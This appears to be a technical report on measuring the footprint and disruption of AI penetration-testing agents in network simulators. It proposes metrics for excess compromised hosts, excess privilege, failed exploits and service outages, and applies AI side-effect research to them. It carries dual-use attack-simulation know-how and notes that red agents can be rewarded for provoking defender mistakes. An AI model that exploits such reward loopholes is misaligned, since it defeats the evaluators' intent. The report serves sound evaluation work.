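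The avoidable share runs from 0 to 1 and shows how close the agent came to taking everything. Its weakness is that it depends on the size of the network. If the company adds 90 machines and the attack stays the same, the share in episode B drops from 0.29 to 0.02. StochNASim generates networks of five to eight hosts, so if the goal requires three, one excess host adds 0.5 to the share in the smallest network and 0.2 in the largest. An evaluator can remove part of the problem by counting in $N$ only the hosts that an attacker could have taken. The share is undefined when the goal requires every host, as it does in NASim's "tiny" scenario, so "tiny" can't be used to measure excess hosts.

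Precision is the share of the agent's compromised hosts that belonged to the best-matching minimal set. Episodes C and D have nearly the same precision, 0.30 and 0.33, although the agent took seven unneeded hosts in C and only two in D. Because precision is a proportion, it falls when the agent captures fewer of the hosts it needs, and it can stay high despite many unneeded captures if the agent also captures many needed hosts. An agent can also score well by doing very little, since one that takes D1 and then stops has a precision of 1. If the agent takes no hosts, precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

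If an evaluator reports $E$, $|C|$, $m$ and $N$ for each network, readers can compute the three scaled versions themselves.

### Weighting hosts by importance

All of these measures treat a receptionist's laptop and a backup server alike. To distinguish them, the evaluator gives each host a weight $w_h$ and adds up the weights of the leftovers:

$$E_w = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_{h \in C \setminus M} w_h.$$

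With invented weights of 1 for a user machine, 2 for a DMZ server and 5 for an internal server, the four episodes score 0, 3, 12 and 2. Episodes B and D tied before, but B now scores slightly worse because one of its two unneeded machines was a DMZ server.

Published simulators offer some starting points for the weights. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives an example from CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's open-source simulator of an attacker moving through a company network, where the reward can be 100 for a domain controller (the server that manages a Windows network's accounts) and 10 for a workstation. The defender's reward in CAGE 2 has the same ten-to-one ratio between servers and user machines. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) ranks the three CAGE 2 subnets from least to most important as User, Enterprise and Operational, without numerical weights.

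Rewards are risky to use as weights because designers choose them to steer the attacker. NASim gives every ordinary host a value of 0 unless the scenario's author sets another, so using the defaults as weights would give a weighted excess of 0 in every episode. The author can also set a negative value, for instance on a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to catch intruders. If that value were used as a weight, breaking into the honeypot would lower the weighted excess and offset other break-ins. In StochNASim, every ordinary host is worth 5, so weighting by value only multiplies $E$ by five.

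The evaluator has to remove the needed hosts before applying weights. In CAGE 2, Claypoole and colleagues found that the B-line attacker concentrated on the Enterprise subnet and rarely entered the User subnet, while Meander spent its shorter episodes mainly on user machines. A weighted count of everything they held could therefore make B-line look more destructive just because its short route runs through important servers.

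A harder problem is that the smallest sufficient set of hosts may not be the least harmful. Suppose an agent can reach its target through either a domain controller or two workstations in a row. The minimal compromise set contains only the domain controller. If the domain controller has a weight of 100 and each workstation has a weight of 10, the domain-controller route has a weighted excess of 0 and the workstation route has a weighted excess of 20. Most network owners would strongly prefer the workstation route. Using the sufficient set with the lowest total weight as the baseline fixes this. In the integer program from the previous section, this means replacing $\sum_h x_h$ with $\sum_h w_h x_h$. The workstation route then scores 0 and the domain-controller route 100.

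The weights can also change how agents rank. With the weights above, an agent that takes S2 unnecessarily scores 5 and one that takes four unneeded user machines scores 4, so the first is worse. If an internal server weighs 3 instead of 5, the order reverses. An evaluator should therefore fix the weights before running any agent and report the unweighted count beside the weighted one.

### Excess privilege

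To measure excess privilege, let $a_h$ be the highest access level in the log for host $h$ (0 for none, 1 for user, 2 for root), and let $\ell_h$ be the lowest level that the goal required there. The excess privilege is

$$P = \sum_{h \in C \cap M} \max(0,\; a_h - \ell_h).$$

If user access is enough to pivot, an agent in the ten-host network needs level 1 on the DMZ server and level 2 on both S1 and B1. An agent that follows episode A except for escalating to root on D1 scores 1.

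The sum covers only the needed hosts. An unneeded host has a required level of 0, so including it would add 1 for user access or 2 for root, even though $E$ already counts that host. The table shows both versions, with invented access levels for the four episodes.

| Episode | Hosts with root | Excess hosts | Excess hosts with root | Excess privilege, needed hosts | Same sum, all hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
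| A | D1, S1, B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | D2, S1, B1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | all ten | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| D | U2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The last column is always the sum of the three before it, so an evaluator who reported both 2 excess hosts and 3 units of excess privilege for episode B would count the same two machines twice. Reporting the number of excess hosts, the number of those the agent rooted, and the excess privilege on the needed hosts keeps all the information without double counting.

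There is a further reason to avoid the sum over all hosts. It treats the step from no access to user access as equal to the step from user to root, and nobody has shown that they are equally serious. On a needed host the difference can only be 0 or 1, so $P$ is just the number of needed hosts on which the agent had root and could have managed with a user account. (Some simulators need a longer scale. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), which introduced CyberBattleSim, lists escalation to administrator and escalation to SYSTEM as separate outcomes.)

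Episode B also raises a question about ties. Both minimal sets leave two excess hosts, but the agent had user access on D1 and root on D2. If the evaluator matches the episode with {D1, S1, B1}, excess privilege is 0 and the agent rooted one excess host. Matching it with {D2, S1, B1} moves that root access into the excess privilege column. Neither choice is wrong, but the evaluator has to make the same one every time. The table uses the set with the fewest excess hosts and, among equals, the one with the least excess privilege:

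```
excess(access, minimal_sets, need):
    taken = hosts with access > 0, minus the starting foothold
    results = []
    for M in minimal_sets:
        extra     = taken - M
        privilege = sum(max(0, access[h] - need[M][h])
                        for h in taken that are also in M)
        rooted    = number of hosts in extra with access 2
        results.append((size(extra), privilege, rooted))
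    return min(results)      # compares extra hosts first, then privilege
```

### The access that pivoting and scanning require

Whether root on D1 is excess depends on the simulator's rules. According to NASim's *Actions*, every action has an attribute, `req_access`, for the access level it requires. For exploits, service scans and operating-system scans, which target remote hosts, NASim checks the level on the pivot host. For subnet scans, process scans and privilege escalations, which run on a machine the agent already holds, it checks the level on that machine. All of these actions require user access by default. Under the defaults, then, user access on D1 is enough to find and attack the next hosts, and root there is excess.

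In StochNASim, by contrast, Simon and colleagues require root for a subnet scan. Even an agent that knows the network in advance must scan, because an exploit works only on a host that the agent has discovered. An agent that enters through D1 has to scan from there, so the needed level on D1 is 2 (root), and the episode that scored 1 under NASim's defaults scores 0.

Because StochNASim extends NASim, an evaluator relying on the general documentation could be wrong by one access level for every pivot host. It is safer to read `req_access` from the scenario itself. NASim's `load_action_list` function returns all the actions, and printing `req_access` for the subnet scans takes a few lines of code.

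Other simulators vary the rule from host to host. C-CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation* describes a generator, for a simulator related to Microsoft's, that makes a random share of nodes require root. For networks like these, the evaluator has to search each time for the combination of access levels on the minimal set that has the lowest total and still reaches the goal. Testing one host at a time isn't enough, because if either of two pivots could run the necessary scan with root, each test would show that user access is sufficient, even though one of the two must have root. The search is short because the sensitive hosts need root anyway, so only the pivots' levels have to be searched.

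An agent's information matters less when counting excess privileges than when counting excess hosts. According to NASim's release notes, seeing a host's value at any access level lets agents learn whether gaining root is worth the time. An agent that has broken into the wrong server and sees a value of 0 therefore has much less excuse for escalating its privileges than it had for breaking in, unless it needs root to scan.

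### Exploits that give root at once

Some exploits give root access directly, such as the FTP exploit in NASim's five-host scenario. If FTP is the only vulnerable service on D1, no attacker can hold D1 with only user access, so it makes little sense to count root there as excess. The needed level should therefore be the lowest one that is sufficient and obtainable with the attacker's tools, which here is root (2).

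If D1 also runs a vulnerable web service, the HTTP exploit would give user access, so the needed level is 1 and an agent that uses FTP has an excess privilege of 1. That score correctly describes the access the agent took. But the FTP exploit costs 1 and succeeds nine times in ten, for an expected cost of about 1.11 per success, while the HTTP exploit costs 3. Any agent that has learned to maximise its return will therefore use FTP and get root. An excess privilege of 1 in every episode would then reflect the scenario's action costs more than the agent, and the evaluator should check those costs before calling one agent more careful than another.

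The log records the type of action that led to root, so it can distinguish deliberate escalation from root gained directly through an exploit. An agent that had user access on D1 and then used another action to become root made a separate decision to escalate. This distinction is lost in scenarios without escalation actions, which NASim allows as long as exploits alone can give root on the sensitive hosts. In CAGE 2, an exploit has a small chance of giving root immediately, so the difference between two runs of the same agent may be due only to luck.

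### Failed exploit attempts

A failed exploit changes neither $E$ nor $P$, so it needs a column of its own. Suppose an agent follows episode A but also tries an SSH exploit, with a 0.6 chance of success, once on U3 and once on U4. On average it will have 1.2 excess hosts, but in 16% of runs both attempts fail and its excess is 0. To catch this, let $A$ be all the hosts at which the agent aimed an exploit that could have worked, plus any others it compromised. The attempted excess is

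$$E_{\text{att}} = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} |A \setminus M|,$$

which is 2 in every one of those runs.

Deciding whether a failed exploit "could have worked" requires checking the true state. NASim distinguishes connection errors (the agent couldn't reach the target), permission errors (its access was too low) and undefined errors, which include random exploit failures. An exploit that failed at random could have added a compromised host, but one blocked by a firewall could not.

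Failed exploits should be counted separately for needed and unneeded hosts, because an agent can fail often without compromising any host it didn't need. StochNASim has two operating systems and two services, with one exploit for each pair. Each host has one operating system and runs one of the two services, so exactly one of the four exploits suits it. The transformer agent that Simon and colleagues describe tried exploits one after another without scanning. If every pair is equally likely, an agent like that makes 1.5 wrong guesses per host on average, or 4.5 over three needed hosts, not counting random failures, and its excess is still 0. Failures on needed hosts are a sign of clumsiness (and of noise that a defender might notice), while failures on other hosts are a sign that the agent was trying to reach hosts it didn't need.

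Microsoft ran an agent that chose its actions at random in a small CyberBattleSim network where about 20 actions are enough to own everything. After about 500 steps, the logs contained many failed attempts, some blocked by firewalls and some made with the wrong credentials. Microsoft says this behaviour should quickly set off alarms on a real network.

NASim's parameterised mode can put an unexpected host on either list. In this mode, an agent chooses a subnet and a host number separately. If the number is too large for the subnet, NASim wraps it round, so a request for host 5 in a three-host subnet becomes an attack on host 2. The attack still counts towards $E$, but the wrapper has to log the address that NASim resolved, or the evaluator will look for a machine that doesn't exist.

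### Ownership counts

CyberBattleSim comes closer than NASim to reporting a footprint, because its attackers earn reward for owning nodes. Microsoft compares agents by the number of steps to the goal and the cumulative reward, and in its benchmark the goal is to own the whole network. C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* defines a similar "Control" goal, where an episode ends when the agent has root on every node it could control. With such a goal every host is necessary, so $E$ is 0 for any agent, as it is for Becker and colleagues' attackers.

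Microsoft also describes the goal more loosely, as owning some portion of the network. This goal is no better for measuring excess. If owning any six of ten nodes is enough and the episode stops at the sixth, a successful agent can't own more nodes than the goal requires.

A count of owned nodes becomes useful once the goal specifies particular machines. According to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), one goal in CyberBattleSim is to own critical nodes such as Azure and SharePoint resources. An evaluator could then compute the minimal sets and find the excess in the list of owned nodes. Agents in CyberBattleSim also collect leaked credentials, and an agent may hold a working password for a machine without ever logging in. Such passwords should be counted separately because the agent hasn't compromised those machines.

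C-CyberBattleSim's reward has separate penalties for several kinds of wasted action, including attacking a node the agent already owns, escalating to a privilege level it already has, and running into a local or remote firewall. These penalties would be useful to log separately, but the reward combines them with the bonuses in one weighted sum.

*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) uses attack cost instead. The simulator represents an attack as a path through a graph of attack steps. An attacker trained to find and access sensitive data reached its targets at a much lower estimated cost than rule-based attackers did, even on systems it hadn't seen in training. A low cost probably goes with few unnecessary steps but, like the return, it doesn't give their number. An evaluator could count them directly by finding the smallest set of steps in the graph that reaches the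 data and applying the formula for $E$ to steps instead of hosts, though one machine may account for several steps.

### Blast radius

Security teams often use the term "blast radius" for how far an intrusion could spread. It sounds like a measure of the footprint, and it isn't one. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, give a precise version. Both work for ColorTokens, a security company. They start from a matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if host $i$ can reach a service on host $j$, and a matrix $W$ whose entries are the probabilities that an attacker can pivot along each connection. Remote-control services such as SSH get high probabilities and database ports low ones. $P_1$ is $A$ with 1s on the diagonal, and each further hop updates the probability that an attacker who starts on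 $i$ compromises $j$:

$$(P_{k+1})_{ij} = 1 - \big(1 - (P_k)_{ij}\big) \prod_{r} \big(1 - (P_k)_{ir} W_{rj}\big).$$

The blast-radius estimate after $K$ hops is the average of all the entries,

$$\text{BRE}_K = \frac{100\%}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} (P_K)_{ij},$$

and a companion measure, lateral-movement susceptibility, is the average without the diagonal. In their three-host example, a web server and an application server can reach each other and only the application server can reach the database directly. After two hops the web server has a 0.3 chance of reaching the database, the entries add up to 6.3, and the blast radius is $6.3/9 = 70\%$. The susceptibility is 0.55.

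The ten-host network shows the difference from a footprint. If every pivot works and B1 sits in its own subnet, an attacker who starts on a DMZ server can reach all 10 hosts (counting the starting one), on a user machine 6, on an internal server 3 and on the database 1. The average is

$$\frac{2 \times 10 + 5 \times 6 + 2 \times 3 + 1}{100} = 57\%.$$

The blast radius is 57% in episodes A, B, C and D because it depends only on the network. The agents compromised 30%, 50%, 100% and 30% of the hosts, respectively. A company can use the blast radius to decide where to put a firewall, but an evaluator can't use it to judge whether an agent behaved well.

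The estimate also rests on assumptions that an evaluator with the true state doesn't need. It treats different routes to a host as independent, which Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge may fail when one stolen password opens several machines. Their model also assumes that the first hop always succeeds, whatever its pivot probability, but they seem to overlook this in their second example. In that example, a workstation reaches a web server with pivot probability $0.1$, and the web server reaches a database with pivot probability $0.2$. They put the chance of compromising the database at about 0.02, but their formula gives 0.2 because the first hop is certain.

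A score based on how much of the network can be reached from the hosts an agent still holds at the end would depend on what the agent did, but it wouldn't distinguish the four agents on this network. Each holds a DMZ server from which an attacker can reach everything, so all four would score 100%. Reachability is more useful for the denominator of the avoidable share, where it identifies the hosts that an agent starting from the internet could have taken but didn't.

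## Measuring disturbance to services

An attacker can compromise only the hosts it needs, take no more access than it needs, and still stop people from working. Counts of excess hosts and excess privilege don't capture this because they measure control of machines, not whether services still run. To measure disturbance, the evaluator also has to log what the network's users tried to do and whether it worked.

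### How a service fails

During an attack, an exploit can crash a service by accident, the attacker can impair it on purpose, or the defender can make it unavailable while responding. NASim models none of these, while CAGE 4 models the last two.

An attacker with root on a CAGE 4 host can deliberately damage services in two ways. According to CAGE Challenge's *Degrade Services*, the DegradeServices action makes every service on the host less reliable, so users' work there fails more often. The Impact action stops a service, but it works only on the operational technology (OT) service that the mission depends on. CAGE Challenge's *Impact* explains that OT services run only on servers in the two Operational Zones, and that the action fails anywhere else. The scripted attacker may try Impact on any host it has rooted, so an evaluator should count successful Impacts separately from attempts.

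The defender can make services unavailable by restoring a host or by using BlockTraffic, which cuts off a whole zone. *CAGE Challenge 4*, the README from TTCP, the defence research group that runs the competition, gives a host being restored as an example of one on which users can't work. The simulation leaves out accidental crashes. In the README's list of actions, an exploit can fail but has no effect on the service it attacks.

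Disturbance can be measured by how long services are impaired or by how many user actions fail. These measures can differ, because if a server is down for 40 steps and nobody contacts it, no user action fails. The simulated user on each host chooses at random between local work, contacting a service, and sleeping, so the same outage may harm many users in one episode and none in the next. The number of failed user actions is the better main measure because it measures harm to people, but the log should also record the number of steps for which each service was impaired.

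### The CAGE 4 reward as a set of counts

CAGE 4's defenders lose points when a user's local work fails, when a user fails to access a service, and when an Impact is completed. The number of points depends on the zone and the phase of the mission. Phase 1 is planning, Phase 2A is the mission in Deployed Network A, and Phase 2B is the mission in Deployed Network B. Each cell in the table gives the points lost for failed local work, failed access and Impact, in that order.

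| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor Network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |
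| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The weights come from TTCP's README. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints them with one difference, a penalty of 3 points instead of 1 for failed access in Restricted Zone B during Phase 2B. An evaluator should read the weights from the installed code.

TTCP labels the third number "Red impact/access" and writes that the defenders lose points when a user accesses a compromised service. Impact can't succeed outside the Operational Zones, so the weights for the other zones presumably apply to that kind of access.

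With $W$, $A$ and $I$ for the numbers of failures of the three kinds in zone $z$ and phase $p$, and $w$, $a$ and $i$ for their weights, the defenders' score is

$$S = -\sum_{z,p} \big( w_{zp} W_{zp} + a_{zp} A_{zp} + i_{zp} I_{zp} \big) - N_{\text{Restore}},$$

where the last term is the one-point charge for each requested Restore. Nobody can work backwards from $S$ to the counts. In Phase 2A, a loss of 10 points could mean that one user in Operational Zone A failed to do some local work, or that ten users at headquarters did. Some failures don't affect the score at all. A user in the active Operational Zone who can't reach a service costs the defenders nothing, and neither does failed local work in the Contractor Network.

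Dense rewards of this kind are also hard to interpret in other ways. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) that combining many penalties and incentives risks biasing agents towards worse and potentially riskier solutions. An evaluator who wants to know what happened to users should therefore report $W$, $A$ and $I$ by zone and apply the weights afterwards, if at all.

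CybORG's `get_reward_breakdown` function should help with this, but Rice and colleagues found that calling it raises an error. The counts have to come from the wrapper, which can save every user's executed action and its result at each step.

### Failures that the attacker did not cause

Hemberg and colleagues note that in CAGE 4, blue loses points when a user can't act, whether a red or a blue action prevented it. They extended the challenge so that red teams can learn too, and in their version red gains reward for the same failures. An attacker trained on it would therefore be rewarded for a defender's mistakes and might learn to provoke them.

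Those mistakes can be frequent. KEEP runs about 77 Restores per episode, and 45.6% of them are correct under the stricter criterion described earlier. If each Restore makes a host unavailable for the five steps it takes, users lose about 385 host-steps per episode, about 210 of them on machines where the attacker wasn't present. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) reports the return along with false positives on recoveries, a useful measure of this problem from the defender's side.

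Users cause trouble as well. By default, one local task in a hundred creates a false alert, and CAGE Challenge's *GreenLocalWork* describes a second small chance that the task comes from a phishing email and creates a red session. CAGE Challenge sets that chance to 0.01 by default. If a user does local work in a third of the 500 steps, the chance of at least one such session on that user's host is

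$$1 - 0.99^{167} \approx 0.81.$$

So the attacker will gain a foothold on most users' machines at some point, even if it never tries to.

### A paired run with an attacker that sleeps

To isolate the attacker's effect, the evaluator can run the same episode twice, once with the attacker and once with an attacker that does nothing. CAGE has included such an attacker, the Sleep script, since its first challenge. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) calls it the SleepAgent.

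1. Save a seed for the network and a seed for the defender's policy.
2. Run the episode with the attacker, logging every user's action, zone and result, and every completed Impact.
3. Reset with the same seeds and the same defender, replace every red agent with a SleepAgent, and run for the same number of steps.
4. For each kind of failure $k$, compute the attributable disruption, $D_k = F_k^{\text{attack}} - F_k^{\text{sleep}}$, where $F_k$ is the number of failures.
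5. Repeat for many seeds and average the differences.

The difference $D_k$ was constructed for this purpose from stated definitions. Here is an invented example for Phase 2A of one episode:

| Kind of failure | With the attacker | Attacker asleep | Difference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed local work, headquarters | 14 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Failed local work, Operational Zone A | 6 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
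| Failed access, Restricted Zone B | 11 | 12 | −1 | −1 |
| Completed Impacts, Operational Zone A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |

The attacker added nine user failures (31, against 22 without the attacker) and two Impacts. Counting all 31 failures would have made the attacker's effect look more than three times as large as it was. The total difference in points is 74, and more than two thirds of it comes from five failed tasks in a single zone.

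The −1 should stay in the table. It may be due to luck, or the defender may have been too busy with the attacker to block traffic it would otherwise have blocked. Replacing negative differences with zero would make every attacker look more disruptive on average, including one that did nothing.

An evaluator can also use the log to see how the attacker caused the extra failures. Suppose that of the 20 local tasks that failed with the attacker active, 9 were on hosts it had degraded and 11 were on hosts the defender was restoring. With the attacker asleep, 10 tasks failed, all on hosts being restored. The attacker then caused nine extra failures directly and one indirectly, by provoking the defender. Both kinds belong in $D_k$ because neither would have happened without the attack, but a network owner could prevent the indirect one with a better defender.

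In the sleeping run, the attacker still has its first foothold, and phishing still creates red sessions, to which the defender may respond. All the red agents must sleep, not just the first (Hemberg and colleagues' setup has six). The evaluator could set the phishing rate to zero in both runs. This reduces the noise but changes the scenario, since the attacker would then have to break into every machine itself. If the evaluator switched off phishing only in the sleeping run, the difference between the runs would include harm from users falling for phishing.

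Foley and Highnam's winning defender scored exactly 0 against a SleepAgent in CAGE 1 at all three episode lengths. A defender loses a point for each restore, so this one never restored a machine needlessly. That doesn't show that users would have no failures in CAGE 4, because CAGE 1's reward, as Foley and Highnam describe it, has no term for user failures. Some of Hemberg and colleagues' defenders reached a reward of 0 against a scripted attacker in CAGE 4, which is some evidence that user failures are avoidable, though the episodes lasted only 75 steps.

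The result also depends heavily on the defender. Rice and colleagues report a score of −6592.68 for a defender that does nothing, about 35 times the loss of KEEP under the standard attacker. An attacker can appear to cause little disruption because the defender was good, or because the defender restored machines so readily that users couldn't work in either run. Attributable disruption is therefore comparable between two attackers only if both faced the same defender.

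### Why matched seeds diverge

The two runs start identically if they use the same seed, but they can diverge from the first step where the attackers act differently. The evaluator wants to measure part of this divergence. For example, an exploit creates an alert, the defender restores a host in response, and a user there can't work.

The rest is an artifact of how programs generate random numbers. A simulator with a single random stream draws the next number from it for every chance event. If the attacker's exploit uses one number and Sleep uses none, every later chance event gets a different number in the two runs. A user who opens a phishing email at step 90 in one run may go to sleep instead in the other, even though the attacker never acted on that user's machine.

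The defender's policy can have the same problem. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, a supervised run uses the same random stream as its control only until the first intervention changes what happens. To remove this noise, a programmer could give every host and user a separate random generator, with each number determined by the seed, the host or user, and the step. User 7 would then draw the same number at step 90 in both runs. The defender would still react differently to different alerts, as it should.

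Without that change, pairing helps only a little. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variance in KEEP's score per episode to the policy's own random draws. If those draws are independent in the two runs, pairing removes only the other 11.1%, and the interval around the average difference narrows by about 6%, to $\sqrt{0.889} \approx 0.94$ of its unpaired width.

Their measurements also suggest roughly how large an effect must be to detect. When they ran the same defender twice on the same networks, the difference in score per episode had a standard deviation of 62 to 101 points. With 100 pairs, a 95% interval around zero therefore extends about 12 to 20 points either way. An attacker that adds 74 points on average would be easy to detect, but one that adds 10 could look harmless. These figures apply to scores, and failure counts need their own noise estimate.

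### Nothing from the start, or nothing at this step

AI safety researchers faced the same question when training agents to avoid side effects, meaning changes to the world that their task doesn't require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared several baselines in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). One is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, which the SleepAgent run estimates. Another, the stepwise baseline, is recomputed at each step as the state that would result if the agent did nothing now, after everything it has already done.

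Training an agent against the first baseline can lead it to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a penalty for departing from that outcome encourages the agent to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact.

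For measurement, the two baselines are closer than they look. Let $V_t$ be the number of failures up to step $t$ plus the average number still to come if the attacker slept from then on. $V_0$ is then the average for the sleeping run, $V_T$ is the total for the attack, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0.$$

The changes at each step add up to the attributable disruption. (Some of each change is luck, which averages out over many runs.) Here is an invented attack that takes the user failures from 22 to 31, as in the earlier example:

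| The attacker's action | Failures expected if it sleeps from then on | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 22 | |
| Exploits an office machine | 25 | +3 |
| Escalates to root | 25 | 0 |
| Degrades the services | 33 | +8 |
| Withdraws from the machine | 31 | −2 |

The changes add up to 9, but the increases alone add up to 11. Researchers who penalise side effects usually count only losses or take absolute values, and the choice of baseline then affects the total. For a network's owner, 9 is the right main figure because withdrawing did reduce the harm. The stepwise version is useful for showing which action caused the damage. Here the exploit had already added three failures before the attacker touched a service, presumably because it would lead the defender to restore the machine.

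The stepwise method takes a lot of computation. Each comparison has to run to the end of the episode, because a Restore may come many steps after the exploit that provoked it. Running one continuation from every step of a 500-step episode takes about 125,000 simulated steps, equal to 250 episodes, and each average needs many continuations. An evaluator could avoid most of this computation by checking only the steps at which the attacker exploited, degraded or stopped something.

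### Reversible and irreversible damage

A service that somebody can restart is a smaller loss than data that nobody can recover. Krakovna and colleagues use a measure that reflects this, called relative reachability:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big( R(s'_t, s) - R(s_t, s),\; 0 \big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $R(x, s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$, with a discount for each step. Breaking a vase gets a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, while moving the vase gets a small penalty or none.

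The measure would give the wrong result if it were applied directly to an attacker. A hacker who gains root on a server can reach more states than before, so the penalty is zero. The measure needs to use the states that the owner or defender can still reach. Even then, it would be low in most of CAGE 4, because Restore can presumably undo most of the damage in five steps. The exception is the Contractor Network, which has no defender.

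Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), chose a measure that does respond to gains. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|.$$

$Q_i$ is the value the agent could obtain for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking an action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing at this step. Because the absolute value counts gains as well as losses, an agent that breaks into an unneeded server would usually incur a penalty even if the server kept running. The penalty measures excess access more than service damage, and it depends on which auxiliary goals the designer chooses.

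*SafeLife 1.0*, by Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), is more directly useful here. Agents in SafeLife build and remove patterns on a board that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so the board keeps changing even if the agent does nothing. SafeLife scores side effects by running the board for longer after the agent has finished and comparing it with a board on which the agent never acted. An evaluator can do the same with CAGE 4 by making the attacker idle at the end of the attack and letting the defender work for, say, another 50 steps. Services that are still impaired then, but work in the paired run, count as lasting damage. For the other services, the number of steps each was impaired measures the damage that the defender repaired.

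Restoring a server does not undo the user actions that already failed. Someone who couldn't use it at step 200 has still lost that step, so neither lasting damage nor outage time can replace the count of failed user actions.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a penalty based on a single randomly generated auxiliary goal could reduce side effects in SafeLife. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This could give the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause, so they used a baseline policy to remove that reason. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans still treated the choice of baseline as an open design decision in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). These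 results are at least five years old, and the experiments used grid worlds rather than computer networks. They are a good guide to which baseline to choose, but they don't show that a penalty would make a modern attack agent careful.

### Adding crashes to NASim

According to its documentation, C-CyberBattleSim can give attackers a bonus for each disrupted node. NASim has no similar feature, but a small wrapper can record simulated crashes. The wrapper needs only one new input, a crash probability for each exploit.

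```
reset(seed):
    down = empty set                   # (host, service) pairs
    dice = random_generator(seed)      # separate from NASim's own
    return env.reset(seed)

step(request):
    out = env.step(request)
    if request is an exploit and it reached the service:
        if dice.random() < crash_prob[request.exploit]:
            down.add((request.target, request.service))
    return out
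```

An exploit reaches the service if there was no connection or permission error and the host runs the service in the true state. Because the wrapper has its own random number generator, the attack proceeds exactly as it would in unmodified NASim. The simulation has no defender or users, so an idle attacker would cause no crashes and the evaluator has no baseline crashes to subtract.

Suppose that an exploit succeeds with probability $p$, crashes the service with probability $q$ on each attempt, and the agent repeats it until it works. The chance that the service crashes at least once is

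$$\frac{q}{1 - (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

With an invented $q$ of 0.05, this is 8.1% for an exploit that works six times in ten ($p = 0.6$) and 5.5% for one that works nine times in ten ($p = 0.9$). The less reliable exploit does more damage because the agent has to try it more times.

In this version, the simulator only logs a crash, and the agent can still exploit the crashed service. If crashes took services down, an agent could lock itself out by crashing the only service it could enter through. That would be more realistic, but it would change the success rate and make new results incomparable with old ones.

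The crash count adds very little to the action log. If an agent attacks a service $n$ times and each attack crashes it with probability $q$, the expected number of crashes there is $1 - (1-q)^n$, which an evaluator can calculate without running the wrapper. The count is therefore a record of exploit attempts, rescaled by crash probabilities that the evaluator made up. Those probabilities can determine which agent looks worse. Suppose one agent attacks four services once each over SSH and another attacks ten once each over HTTP. If SSH exploits crash a service 5% of the time and HTTP exploits 1%, the first agent causes 0.2 crashes on average and the second 0.1. If the probabilities are swapped, the averages are 0.04 and 0.5. An evaluator should try a wide range of probabilities and report only the rankings that stay the same across that range.

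Even a stable ranking wouldn't show how much harm the agents would do on a real network. A real service may crash every time it receives a certain input, or never, whereas the wrapper decides at random, independently for each attempt, whether the service crashes. NASim also treats a crashed payroll server and a crashed print server alike, and since nobody restarts either, the wrapper can't estimate how long an outage would last. Simon and colleagues state that NASimJax, their redesign of NASim, is not intended for questions about low-level exploit mechanics or active defenders. An evaluator would need data on both to predict real outages.

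## Measuring actions outside a stated scope

Counting excess hosts makes sense only if a penetration test has a specific target and the agent should compromise as few hosts as possible to reach it. Many real tests have a wider purpose. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the aims of penetration testing as finding vulnerabilities and seeing how a system behaves under attack. A client may want to know about every weakness on every machine, in which case breaking into a server that gives no further access is part of the job. By that standard, the agent that compromised every host in the ten-host network was thorough, and it would be wrong to count seven of those hosts as excess.

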